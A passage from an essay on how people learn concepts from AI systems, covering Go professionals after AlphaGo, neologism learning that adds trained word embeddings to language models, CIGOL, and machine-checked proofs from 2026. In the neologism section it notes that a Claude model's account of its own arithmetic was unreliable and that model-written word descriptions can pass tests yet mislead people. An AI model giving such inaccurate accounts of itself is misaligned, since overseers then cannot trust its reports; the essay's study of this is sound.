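The peak comes just after AlphaGo's victory, and professionals since 2016 have played with a level of tension close to that of the program Leela Zero. But the rise began eight years before the match, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise coincides with an earlier generation of Go programs, such as *Crazy Stone*, which appeared around 2006. Those programs were much weaker than professionals, so professionals are unlikely to have learned from them. Changes in training, competition or fashion could also have contributed, and the effects of these possible causes can't be separated using a historical record alone.

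More tension does not mean better play. Random moves produced the most tension for most of the game, and among human players tension fell as skill increased, because beginners leave many fights unresolved. To distinguish tension in strong play from tension in weak or random play, the researchers also looked at the distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured. In this comparison, modern professionals were close to the strong programs and far from beginners.

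The change does not seem to come from copying superficial habits. When different Go programs played each other in tournaments, they tended to play far from the previous move and near the edge, but professionals since 2016 have moved slightly in the opposite direction on both. Professionals also make more mistakes as a game becomes complicated, while the programs' error rate stays low. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people have learned to enter more complex positions but still find them hard to handle. If so, professionals have learned that such positions are worth having without gaining all of the skill that makes them worth having for a machine.

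Earlier studies linked exposure to AI with better and more original moves, but also with players settling on fewer patterns. Both findings could be true if players all adopt the same new ideas.

### Inventing words for machine concepts

Unlike Go players, who already had a name for the shoulder hit, the chess grandmasters had no words for anything they learned from AlphaZero, so they could not easily discuss it or ask about it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words, or neologisms, for concepts that people and machines do not share.

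Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a program that prompted people for such words nearly forty years earlier. CIGOL, a learning program by Stephen Muggleton, could invent intermediate concepts. In one session, a user gave it two illegal chess positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. CIGOL first suggested a rule that was too broad, and the user rejected it. It then grouped the pairs of rows "4, 5" and "5, 6" under a new relation, labelled it p39, and prompted the user for a name, which the user gave as "adjacent".

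The name "adjacent" made the relation readable but misleading. At that point p39 covered only two pairs of rows, but a person who reads "adjacent" will assume that it also covers 6 and 7, or 5 and 4. Hewitt and colleagues would avoid this by choosing a word with no existing meaning.

Their method, neologism learning, adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the new word gets its own. The researchers train only this embedding, using examples of preferred and less preferred responses, and leave the model's original weights unchanged. A person can then use the word in an ordinary sentence, and the model works as before whenever the word is absent.

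In the first demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controlled the length of a response and another that produced more varied responses. These two words conveyed human concepts to the model. A third word stood for the model's own concept of a good response, which a person can start to learn by reading what the model writes when a prompt contains that word.

The first two words are evidence that the method gives control, but people could already ask for a longer or more varied answer. Only the third tests whether a word can teach a person a machine's concept. To show that it can, researchers would have to find that people who have studied the word can predict the model's judgements on new responses.

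The examples used in training may also fit more than one concept. If the longer responses among them happen to be more formal, the new word may come to partly mean formality, just as the program's "ripe" came to mean yellow light. People can see from an unfamiliar word that they have something to find out, but not what it is.

Hewitt and colleagues accept the objection that a long description in existing language may be able to express anything a new word can, but say it would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a description every time and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues also accept that people can have a word for a concept without understanding it. Chess players came to share words such as "fork" by playing, watching and discussing a great many games. A new word for one of AlphaZero's concepts would probably need a similar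 history before it was very useful.

A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), asked models to describe their new words in plain English. Such descriptions could be as unreliable as the Claude model's account of how it added 36 and 59, so the researchers put each description into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect on the responses. This is a good test of whether the description works on the model, but a weaker test of whether people will understand it. The researchers also found "machine-only synonyms", words that produced the same behaviour as the new word but seemed unrelated to a human reader, so a description can pass the test and still mislead people.

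### Proofs that a machine has checked

The difference between knowing that an answer is right and understanding it is clearer in mathematics than in chess. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program called a proof checker can confirm every step. The check can succeed even if nobody understands the idea behind the proof.

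AI systems proved several famous results in this way in late 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem was whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. The paper constructs one that does not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, researchers at Anthropic confirmed the argument and proof checkers accepted a formal version, so the result was secure before most specialists could have studied it.

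People still need some understanding to know what a proof checker has confirmed, because it certifies only the statement as written. Somebody has to judge whether the formal definitions match what mathematicians mean. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. It showed that speeds can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's proof in November, about the same equations, needed no outside force. A reader who knew only that a computer had checked a "blowup" proof could easily confuse the two.

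Mathematicians cared about the difference between knowing that a result is true and understanding why long before AI found proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. The geometer William Thurston discussed the resulting controversy in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought it reflected people's desire to understand the proof as well as know that it was correct, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

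A five-page argument gives mathematicians more to work with than Thompson's table gave Roycroft, because it is short enough to read and its steps have to connect the assumptions to the conclusion. Mathematicians can show that they have absorbed its ideas by, for example, using the construction on a related problem or finding a simpler one. Schut and colleagues looked for the same sign of learning when they gave their grandmasters new puzzles instead of repeating the old ones.
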